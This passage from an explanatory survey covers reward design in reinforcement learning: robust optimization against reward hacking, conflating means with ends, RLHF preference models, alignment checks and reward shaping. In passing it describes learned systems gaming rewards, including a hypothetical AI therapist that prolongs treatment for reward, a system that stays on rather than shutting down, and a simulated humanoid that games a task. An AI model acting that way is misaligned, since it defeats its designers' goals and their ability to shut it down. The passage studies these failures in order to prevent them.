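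Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that choosing the best penalty strength this way requires the true reward, which a designer would not have. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With the proxy scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and $p$ for its average under the new one, the guaranteed improvement is

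$$r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$$

standard deviations of the true reward. For $r = 0.6$, $\chi^2 = 4$ and $p = 1.8$ this gives 0.38, slightly more than the 0.33 from the earlier bound. The two bounds become positive at the same point, though, so the new one certifies larger improvements but does not certify any additional policies as safe.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the new policies had better worst-case returns than those of the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. Part of the improvement came from training longer the neural network that both methods use to estimate how unusual a situation is. This network was undertrained in the earlier work, and longer training made the earlier method more robust too.

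A version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features also produces the worst-case weights, so a designer can see which features make the policy most vulnerable. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from the proxy. The designer still has to guess the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several correlation values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

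### When the reward includes means as well as ends

A proxy reward can correlate well with the true reward and still include means as well as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she likes them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream. People often put their beliefs about how to reach a goal into the rewards they write or the choices they make. A learner that assumes the reward contains only ends will then pursue the means for their own sake.

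The model has three states. The common state is worth 0, the means state is worth $-1$ and the goal is worth $M$. Each time the learner tries to leave the common state, it reaches the means state with a small probability $\epsilon$. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which returns it to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step, which comes from always moving on. For $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that average is $0.01 \times 99 / 1.02$, or about 0.97.

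Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 points in the means state, because that state leads to the goal. A learner that stays there gets 5 points per step. If it moves on, it gets 105 points for the two states but then waits about 100 steps for another chance, so it averages about 1.03 points per step. It therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

A much smaller error is enough. Marklund and colleagues call it *conflation* when a proxy mixes a state's true reward with its *value*, the reward a person expects to follow from it. In this example, a mixture of 97% reward and 3% value keeps the learner in the means state. They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the worst outcome follows if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

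They also show that such a proxy can arise from a standard method of learning rewards from people's choices. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards in the behaviour they see. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, and each comparison covers a single step, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the learner fully mistakes the means for the end.

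Marklund and colleagues expect severe problems in environments where states with high reward are hard to revisit but states that are valuable only as steps towards them are easy to revisit. The game *Montezuma's Revenge* is one such environment, since the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, and completing the level ends the game. In 2018 experiments by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The dog that circled through the garden had a similar problem, since its trainers praised steps towards the house, and reaching the house ended the episode.

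Two other examples are hypothetical. In the first, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn that it is good for a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. Treatment should build up to longer periods, but the therapist could collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise, because a cured patient leaves. In the second, the designer wants a system to shut down, but the learned reward includes points for steps towards shutdown, so the system could get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings.

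The damage depends on which quantity the reward represents. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Knox and colleagues showing that the best policies stay the same if the reward is the best policy's advantage rather than its value. But in tests, learned rewards that only approximated this advantage led to poor performance.

Inverse reward design could avoid some of these failures. Suppose a designer rewards both the ladder and the key, and expects the robot to climb the ladder and take the key in training. That behaviour is good whether the designer wants the robot on the ladder or only wants the key, so the learner treats both goals as possible. But if the learner's model of training predicts that the reward would have kept the robot on the ladder, the learner wrongly infers that the designer wanted it there, because it assumes that the reward worked well in training.

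## What does a human preference between two behaviours tell the learner?

Alice had to decide how many points to deduct for lava. Many people who could not choose that number could still say which of two routes they prefer, and a program can learn a reward function from enough of these choices. The designer shows a person pairs of short clips and asks which is better in each pair. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, then learns rewards that would explain the choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on those rewards. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017. It later became a standard way to train chatbots, under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

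### Two accounts of a choice

Fitting the reward model requires a formula that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[\sum_{\sigma_1} \hat r - \sum_{\sigma_2} \hat r\right]\right)}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the clips and each sum adds up the model's rewards $\hat r$ for the steps in one clip. If the first clip's total is 1 point higher, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks it. With a lead of 3 points, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, which is $-\log P$ of the choice the person actually made, averaged over all pairs. At a lead of 3 points, the loss is 0.05 if the person picks the favoured clip and 3.05 if they pick the other.

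The formula allows for occasional mistakes, but it assumes that people compare only the summed reward inside each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that this describes people's choices poorly. They give the example of one car that is speeding towards a brick wall when its clip ends, and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any points by the end of its clip, so the formula predicts that people will usually prefer the first.

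They propose that people compare *regret*, meaning how far each clip departs from the best available behaviour:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $V^{*}(s_t)$ is the best return from the state at step $t$, and $Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)$ is the return from taking the clip's action at that step and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each term is the negative of the action's advantage relative to the best policy, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues measured advantage relative to what the dog usually did. If the task is deterministic, the intermediate values cancel, and regret is the best return from the clip's first state minus both the clip's total reward and the best return from its last state.

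Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. Two clips both start five steps away. In the first, the van drives two steps towards the destination, and in the second, two steps away. Each clip totals −2, so the summed-reward formula gives even odds that a person prefers either one. The best return from the start is −5. The first van ends three steps away and can still finish with $-2-3=-5$, so its regret is 0. The second ends seven steps away and can do no better than $-2-7=-9$, so its regret is 4. With the difference in regret, the same logistic formula gives a 98% chance that a person picks the first clip.

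The two accounts also differ when luck is involved. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high summed reward, but it has positive regret if buying the ticket was a bad bet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked. The two formulas agree when chance plays no part and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode.

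### What the choices leave open

Even if people did compare summed rewards, their choices might not give the learner enough information. Adding 2 points to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so people would make the same choices whether each step was worth −1 or +1. Yet the van should hurry to its destination if each step is worth −1 and never arrive if each step is worth +1. Robots whose trainers gave too much praise had the same problem.

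A person who never makes mistakes causes a different problem, because the learner can infer how they rank outcomes but not how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning some other amount, and declining it gives a certain 0. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, the person prefers winning to the certain 0 and the certain 0 to losing, so the learner cannot tell from these choices whether to take the gamble. Occasional mistakes would help, because their frequency would show how large the differences are.

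Knox and colleagues prove that choices based on regret do not have these problems. The learner can recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one if it is given unlimited choices covering every possible pair of clips. The proof assumes that people follow the regret model and can recognise the best behaviour when they see it.

To test how people choose, researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a delivery task on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the score slightly. Participants learned these values and drove the van before comparing clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

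The average loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward formula, 0.57 for regret and 0.69 for random guessing. Regret described people's choices better than summed reward, but it was still a weak predictor of individual choices, since a loss of 0.57 means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices also depended on how much each clip had improved the van's prospects, which the summed-reward formula leaves out.

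When the learner had only a small share of the choices, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward formula. With larger shares, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward formula's results. Without that batch, the summed-reward formula produced policies worse than random driving.

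Regret is harder to use, though, because the best return depends on the reward function, which changes throughout fitting. The program must therefore keep re-estimating the best return. Knox and colleagues approximated it using policies prepared in advance, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder in a complex task.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most developers use the summed-reward formula anyway. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what the resulting algorithms learn if people actually judge by regret. The algorithms still fit a number to each step so that the sums explain people's choices, but these numbers are then the steps' advantages under the best policy. The algorithms treat these advantages as rewards and train a policy to maximise their sum.

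As Marklund and colleagues noted, using exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so only a policy that always takes a best action gets the highest possible total, 0. The discount factor no longer matters, and training can be faster because each reward shows whether the step was right. But the training is unnecessary, since the learner could take the action with the highest advantage.

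Learned advantages are inexact, and comparisons between equally long clips do not determine the zero point of the advantages. The table shows what happens in the van example if every learned advantage is 1.5 too high.

| Step | True reward | Exact advantage | Learned number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Staying put | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Away from the destination | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

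A van that always takes the step with the highest number drives straight to the destination, but one that maximises the undiscounted sum never arrives, because driving back and forth earns 1 point every two steps forever. In this example, any upward shift of more than 1 has that effect. A downward shift does no harm here, but it could in a task such as patrolling a building, where the best behaviour never ends. If every loop has a negative total, the learner will try to end the episode.

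Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the learned numbers in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with simulated choices based on regret. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which use did better. This may help explain why the summed-reward formula works so well in practice despite describing people's choices poorly. But they don't yet know what determines that sign, so a designer cannot count on getting the right one.

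One precaution is to include clips that continue after the episode has ended, with a reward of 0 for the extra steps. This moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Subtracting the highest number in each state from every number in that state removed the difference in performance. Knox and colleagues advise against doing this subtraction in practice, because if people had compared summed rewards after all, it could change which policy is best.

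The same ambiguity affects chatbots. In the systems the 2023 paper discusses, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, people compared single responses to a prompt, so each clip was one step long. The developers called the learned scores rewards but trained the model to maximise the score of one response at a time, as if the discount factor between turns were 0. This training is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because what a chatbot says now affects the rest of the conversation. The same training is correct if the scores are advantages, because an advantage already includes the effect on later turns.

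The difference would matter if developers added up these scores over a whole conversation. If every acceptable response scored about +2, a ten-turn conversation would score five times as much as a two-turn one. The model could then learn to prolong conversations it should have ended, even though the scores ranked the responses to each prompt correctly.

### Changing how people choose

A designer can try to get people to choose in the way a formula assumes, instead of finding a formula that fits people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this on the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's summed reward or its regret. Showing these values requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment only shows what is possible in principle. In a more practical experiment, people learned to work out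 one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then said which clip scored better on it. A follow-up trained people on the delivery task but tested them on a different one, with a spaceship and new point values.

The table shows how often people picked the clip with the higher summed reward or the lower regret, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

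| Intervention | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |

All the changes were statistically significant except the last. The display experiment had about 40 people per group, but the training experiments had only ten. In every control group, people's choices fitted regret better than summed reward, so training towards regret had less room to make a difference. People who had trained on regret also found it harder to concentrate on the new task and were less confident that they could work out the quantity.

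Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no reliable effect. In a version of the task with random tunnels, one question was meant to make people consider where the van ended up, including by luck, but it moved their choices towards regret, which ignores luck. A designer would therefore need to test a new wording before relying on it.

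The learned rewards usually improved too, but not always. After people had trained on summed reward in the same task, their choices fitted the summed-reward formula much better, yet the rewards learned from those choices led to worse driving than the rewards learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to summed-reward choices leaving out information the learner needs.

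Training people may also change the evidence about what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their training changes only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That is plausible in their experiments, where everyone had learned the same point values beforehand. Outside the laboratory, people have no such list of values. If a designer tells someone to compare the points scored so far, that person has to make up the points first, and anything they care about but didn't assign points to will be missing from the data.

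Training people to compare clips by a particular rule may override their own judgment, and participants' opinions suggest that this is more likely with summed reward than with regret. Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for people trained on summed reward, whose rule was that the clip with more points so far was better, and 6.3 for people trained on regret. However, training on regret also changed people's choices less.

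However, leaving the question unchanged does not make people's answers neutral evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to studies in which people changed their answers because they knew a system would learn from them. They also cite 2026 work on language models by D'Alonzo and colleagues, which treats collecting preferences as survey design. If every question influences the answer, the designer can reasonably choose one whose influence the learner can account for. The designer still has to check that people can answer it without setting aside what they want.

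### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

People's preferences can also be used to check a reward that someone has written by hand. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking by return:

$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

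$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The designer can calculate it without any training and without knowing the true reward.

In their example, a car gets 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages $9-5=4$ points, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. Of the six pairs among these four behaviours, five are in the right order and one is not, which gives a coefficient of $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. A crash penalty of 100 would lower the risky driver's average to −1 and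 raise the coefficient to 1.

The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so a reward with one dangerous error can still score well if there are many easy pairs. It also can't detect problems in situations that the sample leaves out. Like the summed-reward formula, it assumes that people compare behaviours by their return. The true reward for the delivery van gives both two-step clips −2, while a person prefers the one that ends nearer the destination. If the reward and the person agreed on five other pairs, this tie would lower the coefficient to $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or about 0.91, although nothing is wrong with the reward. Comparing complete episodes from the same starting point avoids the problem in tasks without chance.

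Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid task, in which an agent has to find food and water. Participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when a plot of the rankings was added. They also reported less mental effort. But the "expert" ranking used to calculate the coefficient came from the same performance measure that decided which policies were better. The study therefore shows how useful the coefficient is when the ranking is essentially perfect, and a real expert's ranking may not be.

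In a harder test, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Eleven practitioners tried to set the eight weights of a reward function to match that researcher's preferences. Everyone could see the returns of the clips in each pair, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five, though results varied widely within these small groups. The work was slow even with the coefficient, taking an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 without it.

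Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned the coefficient into a training objective for reward models, called Soft-TAC. It differs from cross-entropy mainly in how it treats choices that strongly contradict the current model. Suppose the model scores one clip 5 points higher than another, but the person chose the other. With cross-entropy, that choice produces close to the largest update a single choice can, while with Soft-TAC it has almost no effect, because the objective is nearly flat at such large differences.

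Cross-entropy and Soft-TAC learned different reward weights from the same comparisons in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of laps by which was faster, and each method learned how much to reward progress along the track. The game's usual weight was 1.0. Cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5, because a minority of pairs that the model could not fit cancelled out the rest, while Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0. Drivers trained with the cross-entropy reward averaged about 278 seconds a lap, compared with 271 for Soft-TAC and 276 for the usual reward. In Lunar Lander, where the preferences came from humans, agents landed successfully 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, but this difference was not statistically significant.

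Soft-TAC discounts choices that the reward model cannot fit. This helps when the choices are mistakes, but a person may also make such a choice because they care about something the reward model has no feature for.

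## When should the reward be adjusted to the learner's limits?

A reward that ranks every behaviour exactly as the designer would can still be a poor one to train on. If a robot plans only three steps ahead, a prize ten steps away has no effect on its next move. The designer can make the robot plan further ahead or give it a different reward.

### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, judged a reward by the behaviour it produces in a particular learner. They had evolution in mind, which gives animals likes and dislikes that help them reproduce. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, put a designer in evolution's place. The designer has an objective reward $R_E$, such as 1 for each worm a simulated bird eats. The learner $G$ has settings $\theta$, such as how far ahead it plans, and trains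 on an internal reward $R_I$. The best internal reward is

$$R_I^{*} \in \arg\max_{R_I}\; E\left[F_{R_E}(h) \mid h \sim \langle G(R_I,\theta),\, M\rangle\right]$$

where $h$ is the history that the learner produces in environment $M$, and $F_{R_E}(h)$ is that history's score on the designer's objective. This is the problem that Lee and colleagues later extended to written instructions.

An unlimited planner that knows its environment finds the behaviour with the highest expected score on whatever reward it receives. If it receives $R_E$, no other reward can lead to a higher expected score on $R_E$, so the designer has no reason to adjust the reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for unlimited agents in general. A limited learner may fall well short of the best score on $R_E$, and a different reward may bring it closer.

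In one of their tasks, the bird lives on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm waits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird may need to plan up to eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. A bird that plans only three steps ahead expects no reward from any action when the worm is six steps away, so it moves at random.

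The internal reward combined a reward for eating with a bonus of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0 after one step, 0.9 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred, which encourages the bird to search systematically. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights for the two terms at each planning depth. The resulting reward was never worse than the designer's own, and at some depths it helped as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference at depth 0, where the bird acts at random regardless of the reward, or at depth 8, where the designer's own reward was already optimal.

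Other birds could plan without limit but understood their world poorly. One could not see the worm until it stood on the same square, and could not remember which corridors it had checked. Another could not tell two squares in a dark room apart, and a third misjudged a fan that blew it away from the worm. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

| Bird | Hidden worm | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
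| Acts at random | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Designer's reward | 0.009 | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best internal reward | 74.5 | 89.5 | 80.6 |
| Reference agent | 115.3 | 90.3 | 82.6 |

In the hidden-worm task, the reference agent keeps track of where it has looked. In the other two tasks, it always walks around the trouble spot.

With the designer's reward, the bird looking for hidden worms ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. This is probably because its model predicted food only where it had found food before, so it kept returning to an empty square. In the dark room, the bird went in and out on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward there included a penalty for places where the model's predictions were often wrong, so the bird took the long way round.

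These tasks show what a well-chosen reward can do, but not how often a designer will need one. Sorg and colleagues built the bird tasks to expose particular weaknesses and found each reward by simulating the same learner in the same environment many times.

The best reward may also include things the designer does not value. In a task by Singh and colleagues, only eating counted towards the score, but an agent could not eat while thirsty, and food and water were in different corners of a grid. They tried 3,240 rewards with a Q-learning agent. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. Every reward that did better than the best one ignoring thirst included a thirst penalty, but the size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

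### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A bonus meant as guidance can become the learner's main source of reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent that earns bonuses for unfamiliar states stays with a source of random events and neglects its task. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a similar bonus led agents to seek out danger, a behavior researchers called "dancing with skulls".

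In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$. Any policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it. The method is known as *potential-based reward shaping*.

A loop through three states, A to B to C and back to A, shows why the bonus can't reward going in circles. The discounted bonuses for one lap are

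$$[\gamma\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(A)-\Phi(C)] = -(1-\gamma^3)\,\Phi(A)$$

The potentials of B and C cancel. If the learner circles forever, each lap counts for $\gamma^3$ times the one before, and the bonuses total $-\Phi(A)$. The same cancellation gives $-\Phi(A)$ for every other endless route from A, so the bonus cannot make the loop look better than any of them. Routes that end also total $-\Phi(A)$ if the final state has a potential of 0.

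Suppose the potentials are 0, 1 and 2 and the discount factor is 0.9. The three bonuses are 0.9, 0.8 and −2, and their discounted sum is $0.9 + 0.72 - 1.62 = 0$. A simpler bonus of 1 for each step forward and nothing for the return to A would give a discounted total of 1.9 for one lap and about 7.0 for circling forever. The praise that people gave virtual dogs created loops of this kind.

The guarantee depends on using the learner's own discount factor in the bonus. If the designer keeps these three bonuses but switches to a learner with a discount factor of 0.5, a lap is worth $0.9 + 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.8$, and the learner again gains by circling.

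### Same best policy, different training

Rewards with the same best policy can still produce very different behavior in a limited learner. For example, a planner that looks one step ahead might be in a corridor with a reward of 1 at the far end, five steps away. It values both directions at 0, so it wanders. We can add a bonus equal to the discounted potential of the next position minus the potential of the current one. If the potential is minus the distance to the end and the discount factor is 0.9, a step forward earns $0.9 \times (-4) + 5 = 1.4$ and a step back earns $0.9 \times (-6) + 5 = -0.4$, so the planner walks straight to the end. A planner with unlimited lookahead would do so without the bonus.

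A potential-based bonus affects other algorithms less than one might expect. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues cite Eric Wiewiora's proof that Q-learning with such a bonus makes exactly the same updates as Q-learning that has no bonus but starts from different values. The agent therefore starts out better informed if the potentials are good estimates and has more to unlearn if they are bad.

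Gupta and colleagues prove that the bonus does not change the average update of a basic policy gradient method. The method adds up all the rewards that follow an action, and the bonuses in that sum cancel, leaving only minus the potential of the state where the agent acted. The bonus therefore changes the total for every action in that state by the same amount, so it does not favor any of them. It can also make the updates noisier. A designer who adds the bonus to speed up such a learner may see no benefit, although the theorem about the best policy still holds.

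Sorg and colleagues point out that earlier work on shaping aimed to help a learner settle quickly on its final behaviour, whereas the bird looking for the hidden worm, which cannot remember where it has looked, should never stop exploring. Its bonus is valuable because it changes what the bird does in the long run.

### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Most people adjust rewards by hand until training works. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. To test how much such rewards depend on the learner, Booth and colleagues returned to the task with food and water. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and an agent's score was the number of steps it spent not hungry. A reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

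They trained a Q-learning agent ten times on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agent's score. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. With 107 rewards and four algorithms, the highest correlation was 0.25, between the policy gradient methods PPO and A2C. The correlations for the other five pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.13.

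Some of this disagreement may be noise, because two rankings based on ten runs each would differ somewhat even with identical settings. The largest differences persisted when Booth and colleagues repeated the experiments. With one reward, DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, accumulated 232,055 fed steps over training, while A2C accumulated 107. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

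Another reward function gave −1 in every state except fed and not thirsty, which earned 0.1. Over 1,000 runs, Q-learning averaged about 94,000 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. The paper doesn't explain the difference in this case, but the scale of the returns may be part of the reason. An endless series of −1s is worth −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99, so with 0.99, estimates that start near 0 have to change much more before they settle.

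Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. The ten best would receive a $10 bonus. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain score, but 97% of participants added other rewards. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

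Of the 22 participants whose results allowed a test of overfitting, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that they had abandoned a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than their final one. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The test ignored the algorithm each participant had chosen, so it shows that the final rewards transferred badly, but not that they were wrong for the participants' own agents. The test was also fairly easy to fail, because doing much worse with any one of the three algorithms was enough.

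Sixteen of the 30 final rewards (53%) did not express the task, so even a perfect planner would have done the wrong thing when food and water were in opposite corners. Most participants (83%) had chosen their numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative numbers otherwise. The best policy for that reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. This mistake has nothing to do with the learner's limits, and a stronger algorithm would only make it more obvious.

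The study covers one small grid world, where the true score was known. Projects that last months might produce less overfitting, because people have more time to notice it, or they might produce more, because people have more chances to adjust the reward. Automated methods usually optimise the reward first and then hold it fixed while tuning everything else. Booth and colleagues suggest that if the best reward depends on those other choices, it may be better to optimise the reward and the other choices together.

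### Letting the reward follow the learner

Gupta and colleagues optimise part of the learner along with the reward. The designer supplies a *primary* reward, which measures success, and an *auxiliary* reward, which contains hints such as being near the goal. The learner trains on a mixture $r_w$ of the two, with adjustable weights $w$ and an adjustable discount factor $\gamma'$. The two-level problem is

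$$\max_{w,\,\gamma'}\; J\big(\theta(w,\gamma')\big) - \lambda\gamma', \qquad \theta(w,\gamma') = \mathrm{Alg}(r_w, \gamma')$$

At the inner level, the algorithm trains a policy with parameters $\theta$ on the mixed reward. At the outer level, $J$ scores that policy on the primary reward alone. If a hint leads the robot to hover near the goal without reaching it, the outer level can reduce the hint's weight to 0. The term $-\lambda\gamma'$ favours a low discount factor, and a policy trained with a low discount factor does well only if the mixed reward indicates good actions promptly.

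To improve $w$, the program has to know how a small change in the reward would affect the policy at the end of training. Gupta and colleagues avoid retracing the whole training run by using the fact that a converged algorithm has stopped changing the policy. If $\Delta(\theta, w)$ is the average update, then $\Delta = 0$ at convergence, and it must remain 0 when $w$ changes slightly. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{dw} + \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial w} = 0$$

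which the program can solve for $d\theta/dw$. The derivation assumes that training does converge.

The mixed reward can also compensate for faults in the algorithm. Many policy gradient methods omit a factor of $\gamma^t$ from their updates, so they don't follow the true gradient of the return. Gupta and colleagues prove that if the mixed reward is flexible enough, some choice of $w$ and $\gamma'$ restores the correct update. They report good results on tasks from small examples to high-dimensional control, even with misleading hints. But the method uses only the primary reward to detect bad hints, so it can't correct an error in the primary reward itself.

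A reward can also change while the learner trains. An early example, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), adjusts the reward by gradient ascent during the agent's lifetime. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) compares rewards that an expert designs once with rewards that the expert redesigns to suit the learner's current policy. In one test task, an agent must pick up a key before going to a goal. A reward for picking up the key helps a learner that walks past it, but adds little for one that already picks it up every time. The adaptive method therefore gave different rewards to learners that started with different policies, and changed those rewards during training.

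These methods need an expert who already knows the optimal policy and its value function, so they only work for tasks that somebody can solve. Devidze also proposes a method without an expert, in which the agent learns its own reward signals and combines them with exploration bonuses.

The Reward Design Agent, Lee and colleagues' GPT-5 system, doesn't require such an expert. It keeps the rewards that produce the best trained policies, so those rewards suit the learner. On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, its rewards led to a success rate of 0.90 and an alignment score of 0.95 out of 1. Eureka, the earlier system, reached 0.87 on both. On four harder tasks for a simulated humanoid, the Reward Design Agent's alignment score was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but its success rate was 0.42, slightly lower than Eureka's.

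In the package task, the humanoid succeeded early in the search by leaning on the box with its torso, and its alignment score was only 0.30. After analyzing the videos, GPT-5 rewrote the reward so that forward motion was rewarded only when both hands touched the box. The alignment score rose to 0.68 over the following rounds, although the success rate had already reached its maximum. When Lee and colleagues added the system's components to Eureka one at a time, video analysis produced most of the improvement.

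The rewards that human experts wrote for these benchmarks did much worse, with success rates of 0.74 on the tabletop tasks and 0.08 on the humanoid tasks. Part of the gap may have arisen because the Reward Design Agent revised its rewards after seeing how this particular algorithm responded to them, while the human rewards were not revised. Every test used the same algorithm, so the results do not show how either set of rewards would do with a different one.

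The search also needs several candidates per round. In a smaller test, the success rate was 0.20 with one candidate per round and 1.0 with eight. Some failures may be easier to fix by changing the learner than by changing the reward. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it. Lee and colleagues suggest adding the current subtask to the policy's input.

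### Starting from the goal

Shi and Knox (August 2026) leave the learner almost entirely out of their procedure. The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters. A designer of a self-driving car might list avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks, and find that both matter because they save time. The designer then chooses a measurement for each basic objective, such as trip time in seconds, and removes any that duplicate each other.

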